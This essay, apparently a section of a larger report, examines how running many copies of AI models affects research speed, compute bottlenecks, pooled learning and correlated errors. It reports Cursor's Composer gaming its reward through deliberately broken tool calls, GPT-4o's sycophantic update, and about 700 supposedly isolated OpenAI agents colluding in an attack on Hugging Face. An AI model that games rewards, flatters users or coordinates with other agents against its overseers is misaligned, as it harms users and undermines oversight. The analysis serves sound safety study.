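Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents building a web application from one to 32. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, so eight agents used more tokens than one to build the same application. They treat about eight agents as the efficient size because the number of tokens per agent was lowest there, but this is a poor guide to efficiency because it ignores the total number of tokens, the quality of the application and the time taken to build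 it.

### What the large runs leave open

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported how fewer agents would have done on the same problems. The 100 agents on the Euler equations aren't a fair comparison for the 10,000 on Navier–Stokes, because the 100 worked on a different problem and had no existing Euler proof to start from. OpenAI also changed the model partway through. The result may have come mainly from the number of agents, the better model, the borrowed ideas or the guidance from staff, and one successful run isn't enough to tell which.

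It would help to run the same model on the same problem with the same prompts, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Another group of 10,000 could work without exchanging messages, to measure what communication adds. For a Millennium problem, the largest run would cost several million dollars, which few organisations could afford, but the cycle double cover run was small enough to repeat with one, eight and 64 agents.

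Companies also choose which results to announce. More than half of the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's September effort went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. In August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten long-standing math problems and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 20 problems in total, the cost per solution would be up to $4,000, and if it had tried 200, up to $40,000.

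## Does more computing power keep giving more results?

A developer that doubles its chips might quadruple its output or hardly increase it at all. Output can rise faster than the number of chips because the developer can use the extra computing power to train a better model as well as run more copies of it. But the gain can be very small if the work also depends on something that copies can't speed up, such as a laboratory test.

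### How twice the chips could give four times the output

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued for increasing returns in a March 2025 article for Epoch AI. They assume that a given model's output is proportional to the computing power that runs it, so twice as much inference means twice as many copies and twice the output. They also assume that a developer can trade training for inference. If it cuts training by a factor of x, it can get the same output by increasing inference by a factor of x^c, where c is a number that researchers have to measure. For example, a developer can train a model less and let it make several attempts at each task, or train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one and costs less to run.

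Suppose a developer uses T units of computing power for training and I units for inference. It could cut training to a single unit, which is a reduction by a factor of T, and keep the same output by increasing inference to I × T^c. So the original model gives the same output as a one-unit model running on I × T^c units of inference. The one-unit model's output is proportional to its inference, which gives:

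**output = a constant × I × T^c**

Doubling both I and T multiplies output by 2 × 2^c, or 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier research suggests c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling the chips quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each gets twice as much done with the same inference. If c is 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold.

Human labour lacks this property because each person has to learn separately. Suppose twice as much training makes an engineer twice as productive. A company that doubles its budget can train twice as many engineers or give the same number twice the training. Either choice doubles output, but doing both would take four times the money. An AI developer pays for training once, however many copies it runs. Human economies can still have increasing returns, since a larger population includes more researchers and everyone can use their discoveries.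 An economy of AI workers would have that advantage as well as the one from copying.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that developers can usually trade training computation against inference computation over only a few orders of magnitude. They show that this range is enough if a developer expands both together, because the balance between the two never has to move far from its usual level. Even then, the formula must eventually fail, because it implies that the computation needed per token keeps falling as the number of chips grows, and no model can produce an original token with less than about one operation. For any particular task, more training also makes no useful difference beyond some point.

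They also leave out prices, although a large increase in output would normally lower the price of additional output. The assumption that twice the copies give twice the output is also doubtful when they work on one problem, because the copies duplicate ideas and spend time coordinating.

### When part of the work stays slow

Amdahl's law, which limited the speed of the bug-fixing agent earlier, applies to any project with a stage that copies can't speed up. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

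**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)**

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and copies of an AI model can do 90 days' worth of it 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9.2 times faster overall. Even if the copies worked instantly, it would still take 10 days.

| Share of the work sped up | That share runs 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
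|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once the copies are fast, increasing the share of work they can do helps far more than making them even faster. A more capable model can increase that share by taking over tasks that people had to do before, which extra copies of the same model can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this difference in its model of AI research, where better technology both increases the work each chip does and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

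The law describes how long one project takes. An organisation with more copies can also start more projects and wait for all their results at the same time, but only if the slow stage has room for them. For example, a laboratory with two incubators can't run ten experiments at once if each needs its own incubator.

### Laboratory tests and checking

Specialists have historically taken weeks or months to design a protein that binds to a chosen target. In Anthropic's August 2026 trial, Claude did it in 24-hour sessions for single targets, or in one 48-hour session for all the targets together. Outside laboratories then had to make and test the proteins, which still takes weeks.

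Suppose design used to take 42 days and testing takes 28. Cutting design to one day shortens the project from 70 days to 29, making it about 2.4 times as fast. Cutting design further, to an hour, would save less than one of the remaining 29 days. Designing a binder is also only the first step towards a drug, and Anthropic says many of the later delays have more to do with policy and operations than with the science.

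Some delays, though, come only from waiting in a queue, and running more copies can remove those. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw data from two instruments that chemists use to identify a compound and measure its purity. Claude processed the two files in 23 and 19 minutes. The contract laboratory had delivered its report four days after the first measurement, although its staff spent only about two minutes of hands-on work on a typical file from one of the instruments. The laboratory analyses molecules one at a time, with other jobs in between, whereas copies of a model could analyse every waiting sample at once.

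Copies can also produce ideas faster than a laboratory can test them, which creates a backlog. The backlog can grow faster even when the laboratory runs more tests. For example, if a laboratory goes from 10 new ideas and 8 tests a month to 30 ideas and 12 tests, it runs 50% more tests, but its backlog grows by 18 ideas a month instead of 2.

Answers in biology can be hard to check even when no laboratory test is needed. A team led by Luebbert, who develops tools for tracking virus outbreaks, asked agents to collect genetic sequences from a public database. The models' average accuracy ranged from 17% to 91%. For one question about Ebola, the right answer was 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106, 15 and 5 in three attempts. One of these incomplete sets led to the conclusion that the viruses in the 2014 outbreak had last shared an ancestor in 1922, instead of early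 2014.

Some of the wrong datasets looked plausible, and running more copies would have produced more of them. Luebbert's team instead wrote a conventional program to retrieve the data and let the agents call it. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. Better tools can therefore remove some checking bottlenecks, but someone first has to find where the errors are.

### Copies and experiments need the same chips

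AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so copies of a model could do much of it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits these copies particularly well. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but AI developers mainly want to know whether a new method gives a better model. Agents that can settle well-defined questions, as they did with the Navier–Stokes problem, might therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

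Checking a formal proof takes little computing power, while testing a new training method can take thousands of chips. Chips that are running copies of the model as researchers can't run experiments at the same time. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its research chips for copies and 90% for experiments. Doubling the number of copies reduces its experiments by a ninth. If it gives the copies 80% of the chips, it has eight times as many researchers as it started with but can run less than a quarter as many experiments.

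*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, while experiments used the other 90%. The paper also describes a version of Amdahl's law within AI research. If training a model requires two procedures that each use half the computing power, and copies reduce one procedure's use to zero, training still needs half as much computing power as before. Copies will probably help most with procedures that take little computing power to test, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and help less with new model designs.

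Training also takes time. The longest runs take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If a developer spends three months on research and then three on training, making the research instant would only double the developer's pace. The developer could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

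### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported how much the company's research staff use agents. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at public prices, and one at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

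These figures show that researchers now give agents a great deal of work, but they don't show that research is four times as fast. They count running time, so an agent that works for eight hours and fails still adds a full workday. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

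OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. This comes closer to measuring research, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI doesn't expect the pace of progress to rise as fast as these numbers. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

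In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the next week the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the idle chips, making up for about 85% of the decline. They apparently had plenty of useful experiments waiting, which is some evidence that computing power was already limiting their research.

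Research output takes longer to measure. METR (2026) points out that capability improvements are visible only after a developer has built them into a model, and that analysts then have to separate AI's contribution from those of people and training compute. METR later spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, it concluded that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is stronger evidence than running time, but it leaves out the poorly defined tasks that are hardest for agents. If well-scoped tasks made up 80% of the work and the rest continued at the old pace, research as a whole would be about 1.7 times as fast.

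### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reach the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million such researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands. How much a thousandfold increase in researchers would achieve with the same chips depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

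Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on the speed of research if the elasticity is below 1, but not if it is 1 or above. The table shows how many times faster than today progress would be, using the standard formula with equal weight on research labour and computing power.

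| Elasticity | 1,000 times the research labour | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

The top and bottom rows correspond to two estimates from the same data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly, they estimated the elasticity at 2.58. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing power, a company would use six times as much computing power per researcher.

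They then measured computing power as the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. By this measure, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Better algorithms don't help either, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same proportion.

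The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, so the true ratio may have been very different. A different ratio wouldn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but one that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

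Epoch AI had argued earlier that the elasticity was probably low. It is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI thought that at this level software improvements alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Tom Davidson disputed the comparison with manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By the formula, an elasticity of about 0.7 means that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI progress less than sixfold. Davidson finds this implausible, because such researchers could choose better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. He also notes that economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, and where workers became more numerous but not smarter or faster. His best guess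 is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

Davidson also argues from history. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments close to that size. If those experiments had been essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed down, but it didn't.

But algorithms may have kept improving partly because training runs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly at large scale. If that is typical, millions of copies of an AI researcher working with a fixed number of chips could find better methods but lack the computing power to benefit from them. But developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to keep expanding. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips could look for methods that help at their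 current scale. An experiment that gave some research teams more labour and others more chips would help settle this, but would be expensive.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Even if chips don't hold research back, good ideas may become harder to find. Researchers describe the returns to research effort with a number called r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If copies of the model do all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

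Chan and colleagues, a group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic staff and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. They calculate that software efficiency would first double in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today if r stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress. For two of the three fields, however, the plausible range for r extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on larger training runs.

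Cunningham and colleagues asked whether today's AI, which does only part of the research, can already make progress accelerate without more people or chips. They set r to 1 and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. For progress to sustain itself, that rise has to make research at least 1% more productive, which works out to about 15% for a full point.

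Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true gain would be even further below the threshold. But they also think each point now adds more than it used to. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines Opus 4.8's score with a productivity gain reported for another model, Mythos Preview. With these uncertainties, it can't reliably show whether the process is well short of sustaining itself or about to do so.

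Experts still disagreed widely in late 2026. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10% to 20%. This would mean AI improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it more than 50% likely, and expected AI research to become fully automated in 2027, though with less confidence about the date. Patel had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The writer Ramez Naam took a sceptical view of such self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026)

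Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity are consistent with the case he and Besiroglu made for increasing returns. They argued that output grows more than proportionally when a developer adds chips, but a software-only singularity would have to happen without any added chips.

### What each view means for economic growth

Increasing returns could make the whole economy grow faster and faster if AI systems learned to manufacture chips. Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate this with a simple model in which AI workers use all their output to make more chips. Half the chips run copies and half train better models, so each new chip adds to the number of workers and helps improve them. If c is 1 and both the number of chips and the amount of training start at 1, the number of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time, then after another 0.65, then another 0.43. Under ordinary exponential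 growth, every doubling would take the same time.

In this model the number of chips becomes infinite after 3.14 units of time, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. The model also assumes that chips never wear out and that output is proportional to the number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu present the model only to illustrate a tendency.

A weaker version of the process is already happening. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which developers use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to work more slowly than improvements in software, and warn that it could stall if the economy doesn't grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments.

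If slow tasks hold back the rest, growth rises for a time and then falls back. Suppose the tasks AI can do account for 30% of the economy's costs, and production needs all tasks in fixed proportions. By Amdahl's law, output could rise only 1.43-fold, even if AI did its share instantly and for free. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 3.6 percentage points to annual growth, which is very large for a rich country. Growth would then return to its old rate unless AI took over more of the remaining tasks.

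AI research could also speed up enormously with little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow skills that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in everything at once. In a survey they cite of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey reflects older models and slow adoption as well as any lasting limit on AI's economic effect, so it is weak evidence about what more capable AI could do.

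Evidence from AI research alone isn't enough to choose between these growth forecasts, because the fastest one also requires AI to take over physical production. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems with superhuman skills in every field might not speed up technological progress much, since they would still have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval.

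## What follows from every copy being the same model?

Because all copies of a model have the same weights, a change that improves one copy will work in every other copy. Copies can therefore pool what they learn in a way that people can't. But a bad change can also reach every user at once, and copies are likely to overlook the same mistakes.

### Pooled learning

In his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt calculated that a million copies learning at human speed would gather a million days of experience in one day, or about 2,700 years, which he rounded to 2,500. He credits the argument to Geoffrey Hinton. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) compares ordinary digital computers with hypothetical machines that learn more like brains, using the quirks of their own hardware. Such a machine could pass on its knowledge only by letting another machine imitate its outputs,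 which is slow. Digital copies can study thousands of different datasets and average the resulting changes to their weights.

To do this, a training program calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected the result of each session. Suppose the calculations for four copies' sessions give changes of +3, −1, +4 and +2 millionths for one weight. The average is +2, so the program adds two millionths to that weight. It does the same for billions of other weights and sends the new version to every copy. This wouldn't work with four different models, because a weight in the same position would do a different job in each.

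Averaging helps because each suggestion combines a useful lesson with noise from the accidents of one session. Averaging 100 independent sessions cuts the noise to a tenth, so the developer can trust the result enough to change the weights by a larger amount. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that this adjustment matters in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* When they doubled the number of responses behind each update but kept the same step size, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same score.

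### How much of the experience is redundant?

A million copies working for a day learn less than one worker would in 2,700 years. The worker would build on each year's experience, while the copies all start the day with the same knowledge and many of them meet the same common problems. Once the average of their suggestions is accurate, more sessions of the same kind improve it very little.

Researchers describe this limit with a critical batch size, where a batch is the amount of experience behind one update. Li and colleagues cite a standard formula for it:

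**updates needed = minimum number of updates × (1 + critical size ÷ batch size)**

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates. With batches ten times that size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum. The larger batches therefore reduce the number of updates by 45% but use 5.5 times as much experience in total.

Steinhardt expected this limit to matter little because developers already trained on batches of millions of tokens. Later measurements partly support him for ordinary training on text. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models from several starting points with different batch sizes. The largest batch that did no harm grew quickly early in training, then levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). The usual method of predicting the limit, which Steinhardt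 relied on, gave far too low a figure.

A million copies working at 500 tokens a minute would produce a training batch of 17 million tokens every two seconds. If the developer updated the weights every five hours, the copies would produce almost 9,000 batches between updates. The developer could train on these batches one after another, but most of them would come from a version of the model that the earlier batches' updates had already replaced.

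Li and colleagues also found a limit in reinforcement learning, which is closer to learning from use. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It learned about as much per response in batches of 512 to 8,192 responses, but less per response in batches of 16,384. One response from each of a million copies would make a batch over 120 times larger than the largest that worked well. A wider variety of tasks might raise the limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much a million copies doing different jobs could learn. Still, the 2,500 years is better read as the amount of experience gathered than as the amount learned.

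### What deployed models learn from use

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so a chatbot that seems to remember a user is usually reading notes from a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists three ways a deployed system can improve from experience: storing memories, revising its own instructions, and updating its weights. Notes and instructions can spread a discovery immediately to other copies that have access to them, but they take up context, and the model has to find the right one when it needs it.

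Developers can also collect experience from use and retrain the model periodically. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does this unusually often. It can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before release. The gains are useful but modest for so much experience. In a comparison with real users, the retrained model's code was 2.3% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

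Learning from users can also teach a model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures didn't count against it. In another case, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Every copy of the new version had the habit, whereas a person who found such a trick would affect only their own work.

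Privacy limits how much experience a developer can pool. A model trained on one customer's unpublished work may later help that customer's rivals. This concern led Buckmaster to ask OpenAI about his drafts on fluid motion, and Anthropic faced a similar complaint over the enzyme discovery. Removing names from the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because the valuable part may be the idea itself.

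Notes are easier to control than changes to a model's weights, because a company can keep them on its own systems and delete them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A developer that keeps the earlier weights can go back to them, but it loses the good lessons along with the bad.

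### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 after the new version flattered users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company warned that such behaviour could affect users' mental health or make them too dependent on the model.

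OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew from complaints and other signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that every ChatGPT session receives, which reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

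The cause was partly a change in how OpenAI used feedback. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each response on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

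In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the case, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records that a user enjoyed a flattering answer, but not that the answer may have left them worse off a month later. OpenAI also pooled users' ratings, so people who had never rewarded flattery got the same flattering model.

The checks before release failed for similar reasons. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to go ahead. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's own published rules for its models, which include a section against sycophancy. OpenAI accepted that it should not have released the update. It promised to add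 tests for flattery, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

ChatGPT's new habit of flattery reached its users in two days, and OpenAI removed it within about five. If human advisers had been doing the same work, the habit would have taken years to spread, many advisers would never have picked it up, and it would have been much harder to stop.

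### Why a thousand copies can count as three

Correlated failure greatly reduces the value of asking several copies to check a result. Statisticians measure how closely two checkers' errors match with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For n checkers whose errors all have the same pairwise correlation:

**equivalent number of independent checkers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

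The formula comes from averaging the checkers' errors. If one checker's error has variance v (a measure of how widely it scatters), the average of n independent errors has variance v ÷ n. If the errors have correlation ρ with each other, the variance is v × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n, because their shared part doesn't cancel. Setting this equal to v ÷ m, the variance for m independent checkers, and solving for m gives the formula.

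With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies are worth 1,000 ÷ 300.7, or about 3.3 independent checkers. Most of that value comes from the first few copies:

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

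The formula applies to averaged estimates and, more roughly, to votes. When only one copy needs to find a problem, as in a search for security flaws, the limit is the share of flaws that every copy misses. Suppose each copy misses 10% of flaws, and half of those misses come from a blind spot that all copies share because they have the same weights. Extra copies will soon catch nearly all the other flaws, but 5% of all flaws will remain however many copies search.

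A correlation of 0.3 may be too low for copies of a single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports on 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that require rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

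When the copies in this experiment answered without influencing one another, their answers to each question scattered independently around a central value that was usually wrong. For example, all the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but didn't move the centre any closer to the truth. Users could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy.

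The questions were hard for these fairly small models. But *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) found a similar pattern in stronger models, which had to follow paths through an image and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 47% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. There are so many possible sequences that two wrong answers would almost never match by chance.

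### Different models share errors too

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

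Shared mistakes make the common practice of using one model to grade another less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

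People's errors are also correlated, but usually less so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula, a thousand people with correlations in that range would be equivalent to between 3 and 10 independent forecasters, while any number of models correlated at 0.77 would be equivalent to at most 1.3.

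Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten their responses together. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. Accuracy often matters more than variety, however. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced errors by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

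### When everyone relies on the same model

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

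In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own staff or with an algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining person on its list. Suppose the pool is large and contains one outstanding candidate. A firm's own staff rank that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise, the candidate is far down the list.

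| Methods used | Chance for each firm of hiring the candidate | Chance that either firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 42% | 84% |
| One uses the algorithm | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with staff | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each has a 40% chance of finding the candidate, compared with 42% if neither does. The firm that chooses second gains nothing from using the same list as the first, whereas a separate list would give it another chance to find the candidate. Under these assumptions, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if its success rate is between 75% and 84%. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the loss of a separate list.

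Later work has questioned how serious the problem is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can combine several independent methods and so keep the benefit of variety. In its simulations, this kind of shared algorithm made the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest loss that sharing an algorithm could cause in one kind of hiring market and concluded that it posed no grave risk to overall welfare. Both results are about hiring and don't cover cases where one shared error harms everybody at once, such as a security flaw that every copy overlooks.

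A monoculture can also shut some people out entirely, even if the average quality of decisions stays high. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which firms used language models to rank real résumés and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, since firms that judged applicants perfectly would also agree on whom to reject. But an applicant whom the models misjudge for a shared reason can't escape the mistake by applying to other firms.

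### A tendency repeated across copies

Copies can tend to act in the same ways as well as make the same errors. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another made contact, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that more than 90% of the agents active at the attack's peak had joined quickly.

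In a group of several hundred people, some would probably refuse and others would probably raise the alarm. Tieman and Markou note that refusals were rare in this case, and argue that nearly identical agents can fail together. The incident is consistent with that view but doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because the agents ran on more than one OpenAI model, were in similar circumstances, and could influence one another. Models from one company tend to have similar training, though, so using two of them may add little variety.

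Running many copies also makes rare tendencies important. Suppose a model starts some forbidden activity in one session out of 10,000. A developer that watches 100 test sessions has only a 1% chance of seeing it. If 10,000 copies then run one session each, there is a 63% chance that at least one will start it. If the other copies tend to join an activity already under way, that one copy can be enough to involve hundreds. Having many copies of the same model helps if training has gone well, because nearly every copy would have a strong tendency to refuse.

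### One test and one repair for every copy

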